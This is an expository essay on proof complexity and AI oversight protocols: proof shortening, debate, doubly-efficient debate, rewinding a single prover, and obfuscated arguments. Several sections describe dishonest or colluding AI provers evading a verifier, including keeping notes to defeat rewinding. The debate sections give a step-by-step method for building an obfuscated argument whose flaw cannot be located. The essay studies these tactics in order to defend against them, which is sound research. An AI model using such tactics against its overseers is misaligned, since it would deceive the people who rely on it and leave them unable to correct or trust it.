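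DeDeo's alternative is that the principle is false in general but holds often enough to be useful, because mathematicians work in ways that mostly avoid truths that are hard to prove. When they try to prove a lemma that has no short proof, they eventually give up, perhaps blaming themselves. They also change their definitions until interesting facts become provable, and DeDeo quotes Alexander Grothendieck describing this back-and-forth.

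Selection of this kind seems the better explanation, though it is hard to test because failed attempts leave few records. DeDeo's one candidate for a coincidence without a reason is not convincing. A standard formula, li(n), slightly overestimates the number of primes up to n in every case anyone has computed, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. DeDeo gives the best upper bound on the first such n as e to the power e to the power e⁷⁹, but Carter Bays and Richard Hudson had shown in 2000 that one occurs by about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Number theorists can also explain why the first such n is so large. The formula has a small built-in surplus, which is overcome only when many separate fluctuations in the primes line up.

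If mathematicians succeed because they choose questions with neat answers, an overseer can infer little from their success about other questions. Questions about well-designed software may still be manageable, since its programmers usually had some reason to think it would work.

### Finding a proof that exists

Even when a short proof exists, finding it may be infeasible. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm can find a proof of any tautology in time polynomial in the combined size of the tautology and its shortest proof in that system. Truth tables are automatable because a tautology's only proof is its table, which a computer can write out in time polynomial in the table's size.

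Tree-like resolution is nearly automatable. Suppose a formula with n variables has a tree-like refutation with S lines. The last step combines two branches that assume opposite values of some variable, and one branch has at most S/2 lines. An algorithm can try both values of every variable, looking each time for a refutation at most half as large. When it finds one, it gives that variable the opposite value and continues. The size can halve only log₂ S times, so the search takes at most about n^(c log S) steps for some constant c.

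For general resolution, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that no algorithm can find refutations of roughly the shortest length in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their argument turns any formula F into another formula G, such that finding a short refutation of G would reveal whether F can be true:

1. G describes a supposed resolution refutation of F with a polynomial number of lines. Its variables record what each line contains and which earlier lines it comes from.
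2. Suppose some setting of the variables makes F true. Then G has a short refutation, which goes through the supposed lines in order and shows that each contains something true under that setting. The given clauses do, and every resolution step preserves this. But the last line should be empty, which is a contradiction.
3. Suppose instead that F is contradictory. F then has a real refutation, though perhaps an exponentially long one, and any small part of G's description could be a part of it. A short proof examines too little to find a mistake. Atserias and Müller proved, for a suitable version of G, that any refutation of G must then be nearly exponential in length.

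An algorithm that automated resolution would quickly refute G exactly when F can be true, and so could solve every problem in NP.

The short refutation of G is easy to check and follows one simple idea, but writing it requires values for F's variables that make F true. For example, if F says that some 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, someone who already knows such a group can write the refutation immediately, but anyone else would have to find the group first. Later researchers extended the theorem to cutting planes and constant-depth Frege systems.

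The evidence for full Frege systems comes from cryptography. In 2000 María Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed that if Frege systems were automatable, someone could break a form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret number over a public channel.

For example, the two people publicly choose 77 and 4, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 77. One person secretly picks 4 and publishes 25, the remainder of 4⁴. The other secretly picks 7 and publishes 60, the remainder of 4⁷. The first then calculates 60⁴ and the second calculates 25⁷, and both get the key, 53. An eavesdropper sees 77, 4, 25 and 60 but not the key.

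The published numbers determine the key, so they can't come both from secrets that give an odd key and from secrets that give an even key. Bonet, Pitassi and Raz showed that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of this fact. An eavesdropper could use it as follows:

1. Write one formula stating that some secrets produce 25 and 60 and an odd key, and another stating the same for an even key.
2. The real key is odd, so the real secrets satisfy the odd formula. Substituting them into the short proof that the two formulas contradict each other leaves a short refutation of the even formula.
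3. The eavesdropper can't make that substitution without the secrets. But an automating algorithm would find a refutation of similar size from the even formula alone, which reveals that the key is odd.

The same method gives the other binary digits of the key. Anyone who could break the exchange this way could also factor the public number when it is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do. Nobody knows how to factor such numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could do it.

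Both theorems rest on unproved assumptions and concern the worst case. They also apply to a search that starts from the statement alone, whereas an AI system that has already found a long proof can use it to look for a shorter one. Experiments are needed to find out how much such proofs can be shortened.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

Developers often train AI systems to write Lean proofs by rewarding them only when Lean accepts the result, which gives the systems no incentive to be brief. One such system, Seed-Prover, wrote 4,357 lines for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a fairly small language model to shorten proofs like this. They had no collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so they used Lean to create the training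 data:

1. They extracted 518,000 small theorems from outlines of proofs, removed the trivial ones, and used an existing AI system to prove 145,000 of the rest.
2. The model wrote four simplified versions of each proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones.
3. The model trained on the cases where the best valid version was at least 20% shorter than the original. It then repeated the process, starting from the shortened proofs.

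To shorten a new proof, a program first deletes steps that have no effect. The model then writes 64 candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from that one. Gu and colleagues ran six rounds this way, then two more with 1,024 candidates each. They measured length in tokens, which are units such as names and symbols.

| Source of problems | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
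|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school competitions) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (a university competition) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

The average lengths fell by 78% and 45%, less than the average reduction per proof, because longer proofs shrank by a smaller proportion. The model also halved the length of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs on average.

In one example, the model shortened a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The proof shows that a certain integral equals 22/7 − π. The short version rewrites the fraction inside the integral as a sum of simpler terms, and Lean's automatic procedures complete the proof. A person can check the rewriting by multiplying out.

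But a proof with fewer tokens is not always easier to read. Counting tokens rewards a model for replacing ten simple steps with one call to a powerful automatic procedure, whose work the reader must reconstruct or take on trust. Gu and colleagues note that their method works with any measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate, so an overseer could also penalise steps that do too much at once.

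### The Riemann hypothesis

A far larger test came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis states that the points where the zeta function equals zero, which control how the primes are spread out, all lie on one line, apart from a known set. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified that the proof is correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

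On November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same five theorems and that all six kernels used in the check accepted it. If a person took a minute to read each line and worked 2,080 hours a year, the versions would take this long:

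| Version | Lines | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 17 million | 136 |
| Readable edition, November 25 | 300,000 | 2.4 |
| Compact edition, November 25 | 76,000 | 0.6 |

The counts are not exactly comparable, because those for the two later editions leave out comments and blank lines. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) gives the compact edition 113,000 lines with these included. Sernau compares its 76,000 lines with about 15 million in the original, which makes it about 200 times shorter.

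Deleting unnecessary material achieved little of this. Jay reports that volunteers first used automatic tools to find code that the final theorems never use, but this made up at most about 8% of the total, and the trimmed version failed to compile. Dehaye (2026) records in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that further community work had removed about a fifth of the original by November 26. Sernau's group instead rewrote and reorganised the whole proof.

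The rewriting must have shortened the final argument as well as the background material. Jay says the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. If that share refers to lines, the final argument alone was about a million lines long, over ten times the length of the entire compact edition.

The length of a first machine proof is not a lower bound on the length a proof needs, because it depends partly on how the proof's author worked. Lower bounds in proof complexity apply to every possible proof in a system, including those nobody has tried to find. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as admitting to making the proof long on purpose, because "I find big number extremely hilarious", and betting that most of it is unnecessary.

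The compact edition's length is not a lower bound either, but further shortening may need new ideas. Dehaye found that over 2,000 more changes in the two days after the rewrite left the readable edition at about 480,000 lines, counting comments and blanks. The number of definitions and theorems the final result depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck at a point where small changes no longer help.

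An overseer who receives an unreadable formal proof can thus reasonably ask for a shorter one before giving up. The overseer need not trust the AI system that shortens the proof, since Lean can check that the new version proves the same theorem. But Lean can't check whether people will find the new version easier to follow, and a shorter proof may not be easier. The edition that Sernau's group wrote for human readers is four times as long as the compact one.

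Mathematicians do not yet have a complete readable account. Shortly before the shorter versions appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Estimates of a written proof's length are also unreliable. Jay put it below 1,300 pages by scaling down Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the original. But Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and the real one is about 60,000, according to Landymore. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 300 pages, but it assumes that a line of the compact edition holds no more mathematics than a line of the original, which is unlikely.

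The outline, at least, is readable. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages:

1. Methods from several areas of number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, in ranges of numbers that start as late as we like.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, those sums would break the limit in some range.
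3. The function is symmetric about the line, so there are no unexpected zeros to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of several AI models, shows how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality. However, it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Handbook*, by tamnd, is a book-length version written as ordinary mathematics, apparently without outside review. The Lean code is still the only proof of the main inequality that others have checked.

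## Questioning the prover instead of reading every step

A person who can't read a long proof may still be able to question whoever produced it. Each answer narrows down where a mistake can be, so a few well-chosen questions can expose a false claim that would take years to find by reading.

### Catching a liar

Suppose someone claims to know of a row of dominoes in which domino 0 falls and every falling domino knocks over the next, but domino 2⁴⁰ stays up. If a checker accepts only claims about particular dominoes, proving that no such row exists takes about 1.1 trillion claims. But 40 questions are enough to catch the liar. We first ask whether domino 2³⁹, halfway along, falls. If the liar says yes, we look at the second half of the row, and if no, the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch starts with a falling domino, ends with a standing one and is half as long. After 40 questions,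 the liar has said that some domino falls and the next one stays up, which contradicts the original claim.

In *How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted*, Pudlák and Buss (1995) turned this kind of interrogation into a way to measure proofs. A liar claims to know a setting of the variables that makes some tautology false. A questioner may ask for the truth value of any formula under that setting, and wins when the answers obviously contradict each other, such as "A is true", "B is true" and "A and B is false".

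If the tautology has a Frege proof with S lines, the questioner can always win in about log₂ S questions. Ben-Sasson and Harsha (2010), in *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games*, explain the strategy:

1. The last line of the proof is the tautology, which the liar says is false. So the liar can't say that all S lines are true.
2. Ask whether the first half of the lines are all true. If the answer is yes, ask about the first three quarters, and if it is no, ask about the first quarter. Continue halving until the liar has said that lines 1 to i are all true but lines 1 to i + 1 are not.
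3. Line i + 1 must then be false. If it is an axiom, such as "A or not A", a few questions about its parts produce a clash.
4. Otherwise, line i + 1 is some formula E that follows from earlier lines, such as D and "if D then E". Ask about both. If the liar says that either is false, this clashes with the answer that lines 1 to i are all true. If the liar says that both are true, E can't be false.

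For a proof with a million lines, step 2 takes 20 questions and the other steps take only a few more.

Conversely, any strategy that catches every liar within r questions yields a Frege proof of size about 2ʳ. The minimum number of questions therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the shortest Frege proof's size.

But the questions can be as long as the proof. A single domino contains everything the next step needs, but a step in an ordinary proof may use any earlier line, so the question in step 2 has to cover every earlier line. If each of the million lines has 50 symbols, the first question has 25 million symbols.

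Restricting the questions makes the liar harder to catch. Suppose the tautology is the pigeonhole principle with n holes and the questioner may use only formulas up to some fixed depth. Ben-Sasson and Harsha show that the liar can then survive a number of questions that grows like a power of n. The liar places a few more pigeons with each answer. If no answer places more than k, the liar can continue for about n/k questions before the holes run out. Their result gives another proof of the exponential lower bound for constant-depth Frege systems.

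The questioner could instead point to a written copy of the proof and ask, "Are lines 1 to 500,000 all true?" This question is short, but someone must already have written out the proof.

Catching one liar also doesn't prove that the formula is a tautology. Someone who had a setting of the variables that made it false could avoid being caught by answering every question truthfully. A clash between answers therefore shows only that the person questioned had no such setting or failed to use it. To conclude that the formula is a tautology, we need to know that the questioner's strategy would catch every liar, or that the person questioned would have produced a genuine setting if there were one.

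### Random questions

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover, choosing some of the questions at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that polynomial-time verifiers can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE this way, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

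Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is a problem in PSPACE, so a short conversation with the prover can establish any tautology, even if NP and coNP differ. The transcript is not a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense. A prover who knew the questions in advance could cheat, so the transcript would not convince anyone who doubted that the questions were random.

The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover justify a claim about how many settings of the variables make a formula true. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)". If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not y or z" becomes 1 − y + yz. Their product is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the product over all eight settings therefore gives the number of settings that make the formula true, which is four.

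Suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are five. The first round goes like this:

1. The verifier asks for the total with x left as an unknown. Adding up over y and z gives 2x + 1, which is the honest answer.
2. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. The honest answer gives 1 + 3 = 4, so the prover has to send something else, such as 3x + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5.
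3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 20, and substitutes it for x. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101. The prover's expression gives 61, while the correct one gives 41. The prover must now defend the false claim that the total is 61 when x is 20.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover's expression agrees with the correct one for at most one of the 101 numbers. The next two rounds do the same for y and z. All three variables then have numerical values, so the verifier can compute the product without help. The prover's overall chance of escaping detection is at most 4 in 101, and using a much larger prime makes it negligible.

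To show that a formula with 100 variables is contradictory, the prover claims that the total is 0, and the exchange takes 100 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the prover may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ values.

Probabilistically checkable proofs use similar algebra to make a written proof easy to spot-check. Random checks of an ordinary proof can easily miss a single bad step. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows how to rewrite any proof that a computer can check in polynomial time into a form that is only polynomially longer, where any attempted proof of a false statement fails the test in a fixed fraction of places. A verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of noticing the error. Repeating the test makes the chance of missing it as small as we like, but doesn't show the verifier why a true statement is true.

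### Why the algebra fails for human judgements

The sumcheck verifier could set x to 20, although x started as a truth value, because the formula was written out and could be turned into a polynomial. But suppose one step of a computation is to ask a person whether a passage in a contract is fair. The person can judge any actual passage, but no passage has a yes-or-no feature whose value is 20, and nobody can write the person's judgement as a polynomial.

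Complexity theorists use the word "oracle" for a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all computations can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can both become false when computations can consult an oracle.

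Different algebra would not solve the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient interactive proof with a single prover works for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its million passages are fair. If exactly one is unfair and the prover says that all are fair, a verifier with no other help has to check most of the passages to have a good chance of finding it.

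### Two provers who disagree

A second prover can point out an unfair passage in the first prover's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides who wins.

The paper models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm to work out how much debate adds. A judge working alone can settle questions in P, and one that checks evidence from a single AI system can settle questions in NP. If Alice and Bob both debate optimally for a polynomial number of moves, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

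One example is counting the primes up to some huge number, say 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two smaller counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice divides it again, and after 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge then tests whether it is prime. Bob's choice of a half plays the same role as the random number in the sumcheck protocol, but it needs no algebra. The judge only considers an actual whole number, so the theorem relativises and the method works equally well if the last step is a human judgement.

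However, the honest side may have more work than it can do. Bob needs the correct counts to know which half contains the mistake, and testing every number up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take far too long. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A debate about a million steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption with a model called doubly-efficient debate. They consider a computation with T steps, some of which are human judgements. The honest side, whether Alice or Bob, must be able to win with about as much work as the computation takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements must not grow with T.

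Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a human judgement. Suppose that carrying out the instructions takes a million steps, and that Alice says the answer is yes while Bob disagrees. The debate then has three stages:

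1. Alice writes out the result of all million steps. Where a step needs a human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob carries out the same computation and names one step that Alice got wrong, say number 618,204.
3. The verifier, a simple program, looks up that step and the few earlier results it depends on. If the step is a calculation, the program repeats it. If it is a judgement, the program asks a person. Alice wins if her entry was right, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

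If Alice's record is correct, she wins no matter which step Bob names. If her final answer is wrong, her record must differ from the correct one somewhere, and Bob can find the first wrong entry by comparing her record with his own. The person therefore makes at most one judgement.

The honest side's work is O(T log T), meaning at most a constant times T log T. The logarithm appears because recording a position among a million takes about 20 binary digits. Ignoring the constant, the work for T equal to a million is about 20 million elementary operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

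Another version avoids looking up single entries in a long record. Alice first gives the complete state of the computation after 500,000 steps. Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point, and Alice gives the state halfway through the part he chose. After 20 rounds, one step is left to check. The verifier has to read about 20 complete states, so this version works best when the computation needs little memory.

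The judge needs to read very little in either version. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must read. For a circuit with a million gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the gate Bob disputes, and three for that gate's output and two inputs. More generally, for any question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

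During training, Alice and Bob predict human judgements from what they have learned, and real people answer only the verifier's questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that no person need be involved once the system is in use. Users would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raised no objection.

### When people disagree about a step

The protocol above assumes that a human judgement always has one fixed answer. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version in which Alice predicts the probability that a person will say yes. If she predicts a 75% chance that a person will see a clear flaw in a study and Bob objects, the verifier asks many people. Alice wins if the proportion who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

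Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a million steps. The quantity K measures how sensitive the final result is to such errors. If every probability changes by at most some small amount, the chance of a "yes" at the end changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows like K² but does not depend on T.

That number can be constant but very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires almost 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the whole computation has only a million steps. A tighter analysis of the protocol would presumably reduce this number. But if the result is "yes" only when every step passes, as with a proof, K can be as large as T, in which case the method saves no work.

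In both versions, what people say counts as the truth. If most people make the same mistake about a step, the debater who predicts that mistake wins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests that one person may not always be able to judge even the smallest parts of a task correctly. Its example is how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming, a question on which experts may well disagree. Decomposition could still help if such questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are.

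### Rewinding a single prover

Chen and colleagues object that debate also makes strong assumptions about the debaters. Both need the right incentives and equal ability, and one of them must be telling the truth. If Bob secretly cooperates with Alice, or isn't capable enough to find her mistake, a false answer goes unchallenged.

Simply removing Bob can make the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which judges who questioned a single AI system or person, told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, were less accurate than judges who watched a debate. When the judges questioned a person, many of their errors happened because that person hid the relevant evidence.

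In July 2026 Chen and colleagues showed that a single prover can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it relies on computations where a single judgement can change the result. If a robust computation's claimed result is wrong, many of the judgements behind it must be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong judgement.

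In October Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this approach much cheaper by using the fact that an overseer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. Their protocol has three parts:

1. The prover fills in an answer for every human judgement in the computation. What remains is ordinary calculation, with no black box in it.
2. The verifier uses algebraic methods related to the sumcheck protocol to confirm that the calculation leads from those answers to the claimed result. This requires reading a few entries from a long encoded record that the prover has computed but not sent.
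3. The verifier picks some of the filled-in answers at random and asks people whether they are right.

In part 2, a dishonest prover could try to make up each entry to fit the questions it has already received. To prevent this, the verifier resets the prover before each question to its state just after it computed the record. Each answer then can't depend on the other questions, so the prover can do no better than fix the whole record in advance.

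If a computation contains a million human judgements and its result would stay the same if any 1% of them changed, one run of the protocol needs 180 judgements and accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. Seven runs need 1,260 judgements and reduce that probability to less than 1 in 2,000. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and does not depend on cryptography. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. After the verifier has studied the computation once, its remaining work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is.

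Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of a person. The classifier guesses which digit an image shows from six of its pixels, and is right about 59% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels from the same image and reports whether a majority of the guesses match a proposed digit. In the largest case, the verifier typically needed only 80 of those guesses, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation alone.

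Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test. They chose images for which the vote was not close, and a verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random guesses without any prover. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large AI model means copying its state each time. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, so an AI agent would have to be cut off from outside files and the internet.

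A more basic limitation is that proofs are not robust. A proof is valid only if every step is valid, so changing one judgement can make an invalid proof appear valid. The rewinding protocol would then have to ask a person to make every judgement. In the table, each computation contains a million human judgements, and people always agree on the answers.

| Method | Human judgements | Main assumption about the AI systems |
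|---|---|---|
| Reading every step | 1,000,000 | none |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | an honest debater can find any mistake |
| Rewinding, if the result survives changes to 1% of judgements | 180 per run | the prover keeps no memory after a rewind |
| Rewinding, if one judgement can change the result | 1,000,000 | the prover keeps no memory after a rewind |

Robustness is a reasonable requirement for reasoning that combines many pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that depends on every judgement being right is not very meaningful. They suggest making a computation more robust by asking several people the same question or wording it in several ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for debates that break a claim into parts, and proves that no protocol that treats human judgement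 as a black box can use substantially fewer queries.

To check a proof, an overseer needs either an opponent who can find any bad step or a complete formal version that a computer can verify.

### The steps still have to exist

Doubly-efficient debate greatly reduces how much a person has to read, but it does not shorten the full argument. The debaters must still be able to produce a chain of reasoning that careful people could have checked from beginning to end, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues state as a key limitation.

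This makes debate most useful for expansions that are too long for a person to read but not too long for a computer to write. The 1.1 trillion claims about dominoes are in this range. With 40 operations per claim, the honest side would need about 4.4 × 10¹³ operations. A computer that performs ten billion operations a second would finish in under two hours, and a person would then check one claim.

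For an expansion with 10³⁰ steps, the person's part would still be easy, since even the version with repeated halving would take only about 100 rounds. But the honest side would need about 10³² operations, which would take about three million years on a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second. Many of the expansions in earlier sections are at least this long, including the resolution proof for 2,000 pigeons and the cut-free proof that domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ falls.

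An AI system's reasoning could have the same problem, even though a record of its computation is only polynomially longer than the computation. A model might recognise a pattern instantly because it has learned from trillions of words. To justify its answer in steps that people can judge, it might have to go back through much of that text.

Sometimes the debaters don't need the full expansion. It took 40 questions to catch the liar who claimed that domino 2⁴⁰ stays up, and nobody had to write out the trillion claims. The same method would take 65,536 questions to catch a liar who said this about domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It works because every question has the same simple form and the liar's answers show where to look next. But in most arguments, the honest debater has to know which part is wrong, and a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument in which neither of them can find the error.

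## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob finds Alice's mistake by comparing her full written argument with his own. But if an AI system reasons in steps that no person can judge, an argument expanded into steps people can judge may be far too long to write. Suppose the system's reasoning has 1,000 steps, each step expands into 1,000 simpler ones, and people can judge only the steps at the fourth level. The complete expansion has a trillion steps. If the debaters expand only one disputed step at each level, they write 4,000. In general, with k levels and t steps in each expansion, the debaters would write about tᵏ steps for the complete expansion and k × t for a single path.

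The short path works only if Bob knows which step to dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob can both consult two oracles, one for human judgements and one for the AI system's own judgements. The AI oracle can answer everything the human oracle can and more, but either may reply "don't know". If Alice uses only questions that the AI oracle can answer, Bob can ask it the same questions and spot any wrong answer. But a dishonest Alice can choose 1,000 questions to which the oracle replies "don't know" and make up the answers. If one answer is wrong, Bob can't tell which, so he has to expand all 1,000 steps. Each expansion may contain another 1,000 such questions, and the number of steps he has to check climbs back towards a trillion.

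Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for a wrong argument split into parts so that at least one is false but neither debater can tell which.

### A number with hidden factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Nobody has published its factors. The largest number of this type that anyone has publicly factored, in September 2026, has 896 binary digits, while RSA-2048 has 2,048.

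Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it has a factor no larger than its square root, which has 309 digits. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to say which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again, and after 309 rounds a single number remains, which the judge can test by division. If Bob chose correctly every time, that number is a factor, so a reliable way to win this debate would also be a way to factor RSA-2048. If Bob chooses at random, his chance of success is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

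Yet Bob can find out in a fraction of a second that Alice is wrong. If x is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by x leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 15, dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The same calculation for RSA-2048 takes about 2,000 squarings. A few composite numbers pass this test, but the Miller-Rabin test adds a check that catches them. Both debaters then know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither can find it.

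*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses RSA-2048 to show why the judge can't simply side with Bob. Bob's test relies on a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that this proof contains a mistake, although she doesn't know where. Each debater then claims that the other has made an error but can't locate it. A step that the judge checks at random will always be correct in Bob's proof and almost always correct in Alice's argument.

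Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The lack of a known mistake would then count in his favour but not in Alice's. Barnes and Christiano are concerned about arguments for which nobody can make that case.

Bob might also try to show that Alice can't know what she claims to know. He could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about ranges for the new number. If she again claims that a range has no factor when it contains one of his primes, he can reveal that prime. This works only if Bob can create problems that he has already solved and that Alice can't distinguish from the real one. He can't do this for some problems, such as whether, for a given text x, some text w makes a cryptographic hash of the pair all zeros. Finding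 even one solved example of this problem is believed to be infeasible.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They had already changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. Under the new rules for AI debaters, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued, so if the debater changes its meaning, its answers will conflict with the copy's. But questioning the copy can't reveal where an error is if the debater never knew where it was.

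A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be strong enough to support the answer.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defend it in the same way.

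Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many substantial falsehoods that a false conclusion is easy to support. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they studied. In their examples, finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every claim in the tree.

Honest arguments can have the same structure. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was only between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano think this requirement is probably unreasonable.

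Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 100 at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it, so a judge who accepts every argument that passes the check will accept 99% of these flawed ones. The judge could avoid this by rejecting every argument of this size that depends on each step, but that would also reject the honest ones.

Honest debaters can't always avoid such arguments by giving their real reasons, because those reasons may depend on concepts that the judge lacks. They then have to give a long argument that looks nothing like their original reasoning, and they might not be able to find a mistake in it either.

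Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be small, or so robust that it can be wrong only if many of its parts are. They compare this with the complexity class MA, the questions whose "yes" answers all have short evidence that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check. They think that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in this class. The original debate theorem showed that debate can settle questions in PSPACE, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false part.

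The debaters struggle to locate an error, or to show that they would have located one if it existed. This problem is different from proof length, since the truth may have a short proof, as it does for RSA-2048, and an honest argument may be long but correct at every step. A proof checker avoids the problem by checking every step, but it can't be used when the full argument is too long to write or its steps depend on human judgement.

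### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier task. Bob, now the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in his probabilities. A corrected version of July 2026 fixes an error in the original main theorem. The debate proceeds as follows:

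1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". A computer draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
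4. The computer uses these probabilities to draw a truth value for each subclaim, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. On average, this measures the gap between Bob's earlier probability for the main claim and the one his new probabilities imply. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong direction.
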